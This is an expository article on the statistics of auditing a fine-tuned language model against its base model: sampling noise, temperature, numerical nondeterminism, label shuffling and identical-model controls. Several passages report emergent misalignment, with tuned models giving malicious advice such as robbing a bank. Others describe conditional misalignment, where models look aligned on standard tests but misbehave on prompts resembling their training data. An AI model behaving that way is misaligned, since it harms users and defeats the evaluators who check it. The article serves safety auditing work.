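# Sampling noise and multiple comparisons when comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model

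## Why two identical models can look different

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, usually narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or a company's support chats. Developers fine-tune to change one behavior and often change others too. To find out what changed, an auditor gives the same prompts to the model before fine-tuning (the base model) and after it (the tuned model), then compares the answers. But a language model rarely answers a prompt the same way twice, so the two models' answers will differ even on prompts where fine-tuning changed nothing. An audit with hundreds of comparisons will contain many of these accidental differences.

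An invented audit shows how many. The auditor draws 10 answers to each of 200 prompts from each model and marks every answer misaligned or not. Someone has mixed up the files, though, and both "models" are copies of the same one, which misbehaves on 5% of its answers to every prompt. The number of misaligned answers among 10, call it $k$, then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{10-k}$$

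The copies answer independently, so the probability that both produce the same count $k$ is $P(k)^2$.

| Misaligned answers out of 10 | Probability for one copy | Probability that both copies give this count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | about 0.01% |

The last column adds up to about 46%, which is the share of prompts on which the two counts match. The counts differ on the other 54%, or about 107 of 200 prompts, and the "tuned" copy looks worse on roughly half of those. About 85 prompts differ by one answer and 19 by two. About three will differ by three or more, such as 0 out of 10 against 3 out of 10, and an auditor who reports only those three will seem to have persuasive evidence of a difference even though the models are identical.

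The number of prompts that differ by chance depends on the underlying rate of misbehavior. The same arithmetic gives about 35 prompts at a 1% rate and about 161 at 30%. Both 5% and 30% are realistic rates for tuned models. *Position* (2026) reported 5.88% and 4.52% misaligned answers in two models fine-tuned on benign data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates between 26.8% and 34.5% in three models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. Its test was close in size to the invented one, with 168 prompts and eight answers per prompt.

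### What auditors are looking for

Auditors use so many prompts because fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior on prompts unrelated to that data. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on wrong car-repair advice. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the model's list began with robbing a bank. The full paper behind that summary, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on wrong advice in several fields, including health and law, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice.

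A behavioral diff compares two models' answers to the same prompts to find systematic differences that nobody listed beforehand. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran one on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, had a language model note how each pair of answers differed, grouped the notes that recurred, and turned each group into a one-sentence description. A judge, meaning a language model that scores or labels answers, then checked each description on 500 other prompts. One description said that the newer version used more tables, and when the researchers counted, tables had gone from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. Sampling noise could not plausibly produce such a large gap over so many answers, but most candidate differences in an audit are much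 closer to the noise.

### Five sources of variation

Five things make an audit's results vary: token sampling, nondeterminism, the choice and wording of prompts, judge error, and the randomness of the fine-tuning run. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses three broader categories: the choice of questions, run-to-run randomness, and the design of prompts and scoring. Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires the finer list, because only some of the five can make identical copies look different.

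The binomial arithmetic accounts for noise from token sampling. A model draws each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the model refused under some combinations and fully or partly complied under others. In creative writing, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from one model. The amount of noise can also differ between a tuned model and its base. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*,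 ran the same 440 unsafe requests five times against each model, and the tuned models' scores generally varied more than the base models' scores.

Nondeterminism is the variation that remains when the prompt, settings and seed are fixed. Larsen found that the verdict still changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributed this partly to floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors and partly to the judge.

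If two identical models get the same prompts, the choice of prompts cannot make one look worse than the other. When the models do differ, the choice affects which differences show up and how large they look. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original emergent-misalignment study reported about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that its researchers had picked for interesting behavior, against 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The wording of a question also matters. To separate its effect from sampling noise, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) computes one standard deviation over 10 random seeds with the wording fixed, and another over 30 wordings at temperature 0.

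The judge can add errors after the model has finished. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts should vary less on a clearly misaligned answer, such as one that recommends robbing a bank. A judge can also be repeatable without being accurate. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it scored the same completions again, but it agreed only moderately with a second judge (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the invented audit, a judge that catches every misaligned answer but also flags 3% of the harmless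 ones raises the apparent rate from 5% to 7.85% for both copies, and the expected number of prompts with a chance difference rises from 107 to about 128.

Fine-tuning itself also adds randomness. Training starts from partly random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same recipe yields a somewhat different model each time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, on a benchmark whose size implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between recipes. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, harmfulness scores for a set of fine-tunes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that range comes from token sampling because they used a temperature of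 0.7. Emergent misalignment can also depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and two showed a significant effect on both seeds, while three showed one on only a single seed.

The spread is not always so large. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning five times on resampled documents and found a spread that was small compared with the effects in the rest of the paper, which were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variation between seeds doesn't matter to an auditor deciding whether to release one particular tuned model, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to conclude that a certain training set causes misalignment, because one tuned model is then a sample of size one.

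### The terms of a statistical test

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no real difference. In the invented audit, the null hypothesis is that both models misbehave at the same rate, which is true in this case.

A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the two models are the same. Suppose the base model gives 0 misaligned answers out of 10 on a prompt and the tuned model gives 3 out of 10. If both models have a true rate of 5%, the p-value is 0.014, the probability of a gap of three or more in either direction. In practice, an auditor doesn't know the true rate and needs a test that allows for any shared rate. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.21, which is very little evidence of a difference.

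A *false positive* is a difference that the auditor declares real when the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the auditor knew the 5% rate, that rule would flag every gap of three or more, and a gap that large would have only a 1.4% chance of appearing on a given prompt. Over 200 prompts, the auditor would still expect about three false positives and have a 95% chance of at least one. Corrections for multiple comparisons address this problem. Some control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real.

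*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. Suppose fine-tuning really had raised the rate on one prompt from 5% to 20%. With 10 answers from each model, the tuned model would come out ahead by three or more misaligned answers only about 23% of the time, so the auditor would miss a fourfold increase in roughly three audits out of four. Power applies to training runs too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of runs $n$ needed per recipe to detect a difference $\Delta$ when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$:

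$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

For a 5% significance level and 90% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ about 1.28. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. (Their $\sigma$ comes from only three runs, so these numbers are rough.)

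A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. One misaligned answer out of 10 gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%, which rules out very little. If the auditor pools all 200 prompts and finds 100 misaligned answers in 2,000, the interval is about 4% to 6%.

### Three claims that need different evidence

That last pair of intervals shows why "the tuned model is more misaligned" is too vague to test. It could mean that the average rate moved, that behavior on a particular prompt moved, or that some describable trait is now more common. One of these can be true while another is false, and an audit may have plenty of data to test one and almost none to test another.

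The average rate is the easiest to compare. In the invented audit, with 2,000 answers per model, the two copies' overall rates will fall within about 1.35 percentage points of each other in 95% of repetitions. A real rise from 5% to 7% would be statistically significant about three times in four, even though hardly any single prompt would look remarkable. These figures apply only to the audit's 200 prompts. To generalize to other prompts, the auditor also has to account for chance in which prompts were selected. *GYROval* does this for its own scores by redrawing its test items at random 2,000 times and recomputing the result, so its intervals don't include any effect of rewording the items.

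A claim about one prompt needs many answers to that prompt, and answers to the other 199 prompts don't help much. If a single prompt went from 5% misaligned answers to 85%, the average over the bank would rise by 0.4 percentage points, well inside the noise. Such unevenness is normal in emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, with average harmlessness scores that can range from 73 to 99 depending on the question. The study drew 50 or 100 answers to each question to measure this. How the auditor chose the prompt also matters. An auditor who picks the prompt with the largest gap of 200 has in effect run 200 tests, not the single test that a prompt fixed in advance would get.

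A described trait, such as "gives reckless financial advice" or "uses more tables", has a further problem because someone wrote the description after looking at the answers. Given 107 prompts with accidental differences, a person or a language model can nearly always find a sentence that fits a good number of them. The description therefore has to be tested on answers that weren't used to write it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) build their method around this test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One language model proposes a description from a first set of answers. A second then scores how well answers to other prompts fit the description, without being told which model wrote them. Because Pope and colleagues treat these scores as noisy measurements, they keep the description only if a statistical test shows that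 the scores separate the two models by more than chance.

A rare trait can still pass such a test. Kempf and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with its base model. One description of the difference was that the tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. According to the judge, this applied to only 3.4% of the held-out pairs of answers, about 17 out of 500, but in every one of them the tuned model gave the advice. If each of those 17 had been a coin flip, the chance of all of them pointing to the same model would be about 1 in 65,000. The method can also miss a real difference for reasons unrelated to noise. Another of their models had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither of the two diffing methods they tried found this, because few of the prompts could reveal the assumption.

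## Decoding settings, temperature and nondeterminism

A poorly chosen set of prompts can hide a real difference between two models, and so can the settings with which the auditor draws the answers. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The decoding settings are the rules for turning those scores into one chosen token. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing token $i$ is

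$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. With only two options, temperature raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a single token decides whether an answer turns harmful, and the harmful option has a probability of 1% at $T=1$, or odds of 1 to 99. Lowering the temperature to $T=0.5$ squares the odds to 1 to 9,801, and the probability drops to about 0.01%.

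| Harmful option at T=1 | At T=0.7 | At T=0.5 | At T=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.01% | never |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.3% | never |
| 20% | 12% | 6% | never |
| 49% | 48.6% | 48% | never |
| 51% | 51.4% | 52% | always |

In the invented audit, with 2,000 answers per model, a 1% option would appear in about 20 answers at $T=1$, in about three at $T=0.7$, and probably in none at $T=0.5$. If fine-tuning raised that option from 1% to 5%, the auditor would expect 20 harmful answers against 100 at $T=1$, but only zero against five or six at $T=0.5$. The ratio between the two models is larger at the lower temperature, yet the evidence is much weaker because there are so few harmful answers to count. (Real answers can turn harmful at many points, so the exact numbers will differ.)

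Many systems also remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. With a top-p of 0.95, a token at 99% fills the set by itself, so the 1% option can't occur however many answers the auditor draws. Fine-tuning could raise a harmful option from 0.1% to 4.9% without producing any harmful answers, but a further rise to 5.1% would make the option appear at its full rate.

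The order in which temperature and the token cutoff are applied also matters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a server runs the model it is supposed to run, describes two common sampling procedures, one that cuts off tokens before applying temperature and one that does so afterwards. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied first, a top-p of 0.95 removes the less likely of two tokens whenever its probability at $T=1$ was below about 11%.

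### Temperature 0

The formula doesn't work at $T=0$, where the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). This seems to remove the noise by removing the random draw, but it also replaces a rate with a yes or no, as the last column of the table shows. If fine-tuning moves one token from 49% to 51%, the whole answer can change, although users would hardly notice the difference at $T=1$. The greedy answer stays the same if fine-tuning moves a token that leads to a harmful answer from 1% to 20% and the other option keeps the remaining 80%, even though the harmful answer becomes twenty times as common at $T=1$.

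Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself endlessly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) counted answers that ran past the length limit, usually because of such loops. In eight of the ten affected models, this happened less and less often as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. It was negligible with 32,000 tokens of context, but at 200,000 tokens even a strong model, Qwen3 Next 80B, ran past the limit in 4.8% of its answers at $T=0$. Loops are unlikely to appear in an audit with short prompts, but an auditor testing a model on long documents might mistake them for an effect of fine-tuning.

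Ten greedy answers to one prompt may be identical, in which case the auditor has one observation rather than ten. They may also differ, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### How rounding errors change a text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, where rounding is coarse. The common format BF16 has 7 bits for a number's digits and FP16 has 10, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

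The order of the additions depends on how the graphics processor divides up the work. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute variation in this order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit, even though many cores were working in parallel. They attribute the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size determines how the processor splits up each sum, and it changes with the load on the server, so the result for one user's prompt depends slightly on how many other people are sending prompts at that moment. When they rewrote the operations to keep the order of additions the same at every batch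 size, the variation disappeared. This is strong evidence for their explanation, at least on fixed hardware.

A rounding error usually has no visible effect because one token is much more probable than the others. It matters when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Every later token depends on the words before it, so the two texts then diverge.

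Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close these ties are. They ran a small model on 100 math problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the two outputs diverged on 59 of them. The median gap between the top two logits at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and the gap was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases. For comparison prompts on which the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

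Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities instead of the text, running each prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The softmax formula explains why. With two options, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the logits changes the probability by about

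$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is about 25 times larger at $p=50\%$ than at $p=1\%$. So numerical noise can easily tip a close choice, but it adds or removes very few occurrences of a rare one.

### How large the effect is

Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 responses from the open model Qwen3-235B at $T=0$, each time asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

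Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

Nine points on 30 problems is fewer than three answers. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, more than 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged somewhere, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 1 point. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming tasks. One model's BF16 and FP16 outputs matched exactly on only 26% of the tasks, but their pass/fail test results matched 97.6% of the time. The wording of answers is much less stable than their overall correctness, but switching the number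 format in the same model still changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of a set of math problems.

Numerical noise matters less when the auditor samples at a temperature above zero and averages the results. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers to each MATH500 problem at $T=0.7$ and compared average accuracy across six setups. The standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.6 points in BF16. Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, because the FP32 averages also varied by up to 0.3 points. An audit that draws many answers at $T=1$ already includes numerical noise in its estimate of sampling variation.

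Nondeterminism is a more serious problem if it affects the two models differently, for example because one runs in BF16 and the other in FP16, or because one runs on a busy server. More samples won't help then, because averaging doesn't remove the difference. The auditor can't rely on the choice of batch size to avoid the problem either, because Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more in large ones.

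Exact repeatability is possible but takes more compute. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Thinking Machines Lab's modified operations raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42, though its researchers had not put much effort into making them fast. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that slows down only the requests that need a repeatable answer. Yuan and colleagues advise sampling repeatedly at a nonzero temperature and reporting error bars when compute allows, and using FP32 when relying on a single greedy run. Repeated sampling is clearly better for an audit of rates. Repeatability is still useful for reproducing a particular alarming answer later, but it doesn't show how often the model would give that answer.

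### Checking a server with a shared seed

If differences between two servers can look like effects of fine-tuning, the auditor needs a way to detect them. Karvonen and colleagues built one from the way most current software samples tokens. For each token $i$, the software draws a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and picks the token with the largest value of

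$$z_i + T g_i$$

This gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. The seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the weights, settings and seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

The Token-DiFR method feeds a server's output through a trusted copy of the model and compares the server's token with the copy's choice at every position. The score is zero if the two match, and otherwise it is the amount by which the server's token fell short of the copy's choice. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from setups known to be correct.

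More than 98% of tokens matched under correct setups. The match rate can be this high even though whole texts often diverge, because the copy follows the server's text at each position, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest. If 98% of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, an entire 300-token answer will match only about 0.2% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues report detection as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from a faulty setup scores higher than one from a correct setup, where 0.5 is chance. They tested quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. With 300 tokens, their method detected a model quantized to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. Storing the model's record of the preceding text in 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest fault to detect was a temperature of 1.1 instead of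 1.0. On Qwen3-30B, its AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the correct setups included different processors. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Two of their results matter for audits. For Qwen3-30B, switching between vLLM and Hugging Face's software, two popular programs for running models, changed the output about as much as the 8-bit storage did, though the two smaller models showed almost no such effect. They also tested five companies that served the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the five used an older chat template (the hidden formatting around a user's message) and an older system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation), which probably explains much of the difference between their outputs and the reference. An auditor who got the base model's answers from one of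 these two companies and ran the tuned model themselves would be comparing models with different templates and system prompts.

The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It doesn't need the seed at $T=0$, so a greedy spot check is practical even if the auditor samples the main answers at $T=1$.

### Sharing a seed between different models

The base and tuned models have different weights, so the same seed won't generally produce the same text. It can still make the comparison more precise. If both models face the same random numbers, neither gets luckier draws than the other. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how this works. Let $R_b$ and $R_t$ be the scores of the two models' answers, for instance 1 for misaligned and 0 for not. The expected difference is the same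 with shared or separate seeds, but the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}} - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_b,R_t)$$

where the covariance is the one under shared seeds. If the models tend to misbehave on the same draws, it is positive and the comparison needs fewer answers.

A single-token answer might be misaligned 5% of the time in the base model and 7% in the tuned model. With shared seeds, both answers are misaligned in 5% of draws, and only the tuned model's answer is misaligned in another 2%. The variance of the difference is 0.020, compared with 0.113 for independent seeds, so the auditor needs less than a fifth as many answers. On benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, math and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer answers with shared seeds. They expect the method to work well for fine-tuned versions of one model, because these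 assign similar probabilities to most tokens. The method requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

Sharing a seed will probably help less with long, open-ended answers. Once the two texts differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different sentences, so the scores are less likely to agree. A single pair of answers is also uninformative, even with a shared seed. On a perfectly repeatable system, any difference between the texts must come from the change in weights, but that change may only have moved one token's probability from 49% to 51%. The auditor still has to count results over many seeds, with a different seed for each of the 10 answers to a prompt, and use a test for paired data.

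Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when a judge compares two models' answers side by side and picks a winner, shared and separate seeds can produce different win rates even with unlimited data, and different rankings if there are more than two models.

### Choosing the settings

An auditor can reasonably sample either at the deployment temperature and top-p or at $T=1$ with a top-p of 1, which means no cutoff. Sampling at the deployment settings measures how often users will see a behavior, which is what matters for deciding whether to release a product. At $T=1$ with no cutoff, the answers follow the model's own probabilities, so rare behavior has a better chance of appearing and isn't cut off. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used these settings. They are also the better choice for a model whose weights the developer will publish, since users can then decode it however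 they like. An auditor with enough budget can search for differences at $T=1$ and then measure them at the deployment settings. The auditor has to choose the settings before seeing the results, because trying several temperatures and reporting the most striking result creates extra chances for a false positive.

Everything else about the serving setup should be the same for both models: software version, processor type and number, batch size and number format. This matters most with quantization. If a company plans to release the tuned model in 4-bit form, the auditor should test both models in 4-bit form. Comparing a 4-bit tuned model with a 16-bit base model shows what will change for users, but not how much of the change came from fine-tuning.

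The system prompt and chat template should also match, so that exactly the same text reaches both models. The software may add its own instructions even when the user messages are identical. The deployment system prompt, if there is one, is the natural choice. Testing the models without it is a separate comparison.

An equal length limit keeps one model from having more room to misbehave than the other, but a tight limit can still bias the comparison. If fine-tuning made the answers longer, the limit cuts off more of the tuned model's text, including any harmful advice near the end. A generous limit takes more compute but largely avoids this. The auditor should record the share of each model's answers that hit the limit, since a large gap is a sign that the limit is affecting the results.

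Finally, the auditor should interleave the two models' requests in random order. Server load changes over the day, and companies change their software without notice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. An auditor who collected the base model's answers before such a bug and the tuned model's answers during it would wrongly attribute the bug's effects to fine-tuning. With interleaved requests, a service-wide fault affects both models about equally. Interleaving can't correct for a fault on a server that only one of the models uses, so both should run on the same machines where possible.

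## Control comparisons that measure the noise

Matching the settings removes some false differences, but the auditor still doesn't know how many remain. The formula that gave 107 accidental differences assumed a known rate of misalignment, the same on every prompt, and a judge that makes no mistakes, and a real audit has none of these. An identical-model control measures the false differences directly. The auditor draws two batches of answers from the base model, labels one "tuned", and runs the whole procedure on the pair. Since both batches come from the same model, any difference the procedure finds is false.

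In the invented audit, the control requires 2,000 extra answers, because the auditor already has one batch from the base model and needs only a second. The auditor runs both batches through the same judge, statistical tests and corrections for multiple comparisons as the real data, since leaving out a step would hide the errors it introduces. For example, a judge that can see the file names may mark answers labeled "tuned" more harshly, and the control will reveal this only if the second batch carries that label. The servers should also match those used in the real comparison. If the base model's answers come from a company's service and the tuned model's from the auditor's own machine, one control batch should come from each.

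A single run of the control gives only a rough estimate of how many prompts are flagged by chance. If the auditor flags every prompt where the counts of misaligned answers differ by three or more, two copies of a model with a 5% misalignment rate produce about 2.9 flagged prompts on average, but one run can easily produce none or six. If the average over many runs is 2.9 and the real comparison flags 12 prompts, about three of the 12 are probably due to chance, although the control can't show which three.

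A second control compares two batches of answers from the tuned model. It is useful if the auditor plans to rank prompts by how badly the tuned model behaves on them. At a misalignment rate of 30%, chance alone makes most of the counts differ between the batches, so much of the ranking would change if the auditor sampled new answers.

### Shuffling the labels

Another form of the control needs no new answers. For each of the 200 prompts, the auditor pools the 20 answers, 10 from each model, and splits them at random into two groups of 10, one labeled "base" and the other "tuned". The auditor then recomputes the result, and repeats the shuffling and recomputing many times. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the real labels amount to one more random split, so the real result should look like the shuffled ones.

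Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the p-value for this test. If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added ones count the real labeling as one of the possible arrangements. Many programs compute $b/m$ instead, which makes the p-value too small. With 20 shuffles, $b/m$ is 0.05 or less about 9.5% of the time when there is no real difference. It can also be exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and gets about 30 zeros even though no gene has any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions and proofs behind the formula. The formula is exact if every shuffle gives a different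 arrangement, and slightly conservative if the same arrangement can come up twice.

The formula also sets a minimum number of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.001. A Bonferroni correction for 200 prompts lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so a prompt can pass only if the auditor runs at least 3,999 shuffles, which takes a computer very little time.

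For one prompt, it's possible to work out every shuffle by hand. If the base model gave no misaligned answers and the tuned model gave three, the question is how often a random deal puts all three into the same group:

$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{240}{1140} \approx 0.21$$

This matches the p-value from Fisher's exact test on the same counts, because that test is a label shuffle that goes through every arrangement. Shuffling is more useful for results that have no standard test, such as the number of flagged prompts in the whole audit. If the two models were identical and each prompt had a 5% chance of being flagged, roughly one shuffle in six would flag five or more prompts, so a count of five is weak evidence of a difference. About one shuffle in a hundred would flag eight or more.

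The auditor has to shuffle answers within each prompt, not across the whole bank. Suppose both models always misbehave on the same 10 prompts and never on the other 190. Shuffling within prompts then gives a difference of zero every time, which is correct. Shuffling all 4,000 answers together would spread the 200 misaligned ones randomly between the two models, and their overall rates would typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points. The auditor would overestimate the noise and could miss a real change.

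Shuffling can't entirely replace the full control, because it starts from answers the judge has already scored. If the judge scored answers labeled "tuned" more harshly, or one server had a fault, the bias is already in the scores and will look like a real difference. A sensible compromise is to run the full control once or twice to check the procedure and use shuffling for the p-values.

### What identical models can and can't reveal

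Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team ran an identical-model control on a diffing agent, a language model that writes its own prompts to look for differences between two other models. The team ran the agent from 50 different starting prompts and told it to assume that the models were identical, reporting a difference only if the evidence against this was significant at the 5% level. The team describes the false positive rate on identical models as generally low. The agent both proposed and validated differences in a single run, and the team expects the rate to fall substantially if a separate agent does the validation.

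Fifty runs can't establish that the false positive rate is very low. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of seeing no false positives in 50 runs is $(1-r)^{50}$, which is still 5% when $r$ is about 6%. Two false positives in 50 runs would be consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

Another of the team's examples also looks like a false positive. They had set up a model to switch to British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake. The agent instead reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. That question contains no spelling mistake, so the models should have behaved the same on it.

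A procedure that never finds a difference would pass the control, so the auditor also needs a test with a planted difference. Google DeepMind planted several by giving one model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to any prompt of under 30 words. The agent often found the changed behavior but was worse at working out which prompts triggered it.

Detecting a planted difference shows only that the procedure can find differences of that kind. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that seem aligned on standard tests but misbehave when the prompt resembles their original training data. This can happen when developers try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing benign examples into the harmful data or by fine-tuning on harmless conversations afterwards. If no prompt in the bank resembles the training data, the audit will miss the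 problem, and the identical-model control will not reveal that gap.

The control also can't reveal a judge's bias about style. A judge that tends to mark short answers as careless treats two batches from the same model equally, because their answers are about the same length. But if fine-tuning shortens the answers, the judge will report more misalignment in the tuned model.

### Why a difference from the base model is weak evidence

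Almost any fine-tuning changes the length and style of a model's answers. Google DeepMind's team ran their agent on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agent did not find this behavior, but it found that the original model wrote long answers with headers and bullet points, while the tuned model wrote a single short paragraph and was less likely to point out that it was an AI. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be real. The team suspects that many models trained to have one odd behavior are also slightly damaged in similar ways.

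With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the base model's answers average 300 words and the tuned model's 310, with a standard deviation of 150 words in each. With 2,000 answers from each model, the p-value is about 0.035. The null hypothesis that the two models are the same is nearly always false, so rejecting it is little evidence of whether fine-tuning did any harm. It is more useful to compare the tuned model with one that went through similar training on harmless data.

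### A copy tuned on harmless data

The auditor fine-tunes a second copy of the base model with the same recipe and prompts, but with harmless answers in place of the suspect ones. Changes that appear in both models probably come from the format or from fine-tuning in general, while those that appear only in the suspect model are more likely to come from the content of its training data.

Suppose the misalignment rate in the invented audit is 5% for the base model, 7% for the tuned model and 6.5% for the harmless copy, with 2,000 answers from each. The tuned model's rate is significantly higher than the base model's (p ≈ 0.008). But it is only 0.5 percentage points higher than the harmless copy's, and the standard error of that difference is 0.8 points. The audit therefore provides good evidence that the tuned model is worse than the base model, but almost none that the suspect data caused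 the increase.

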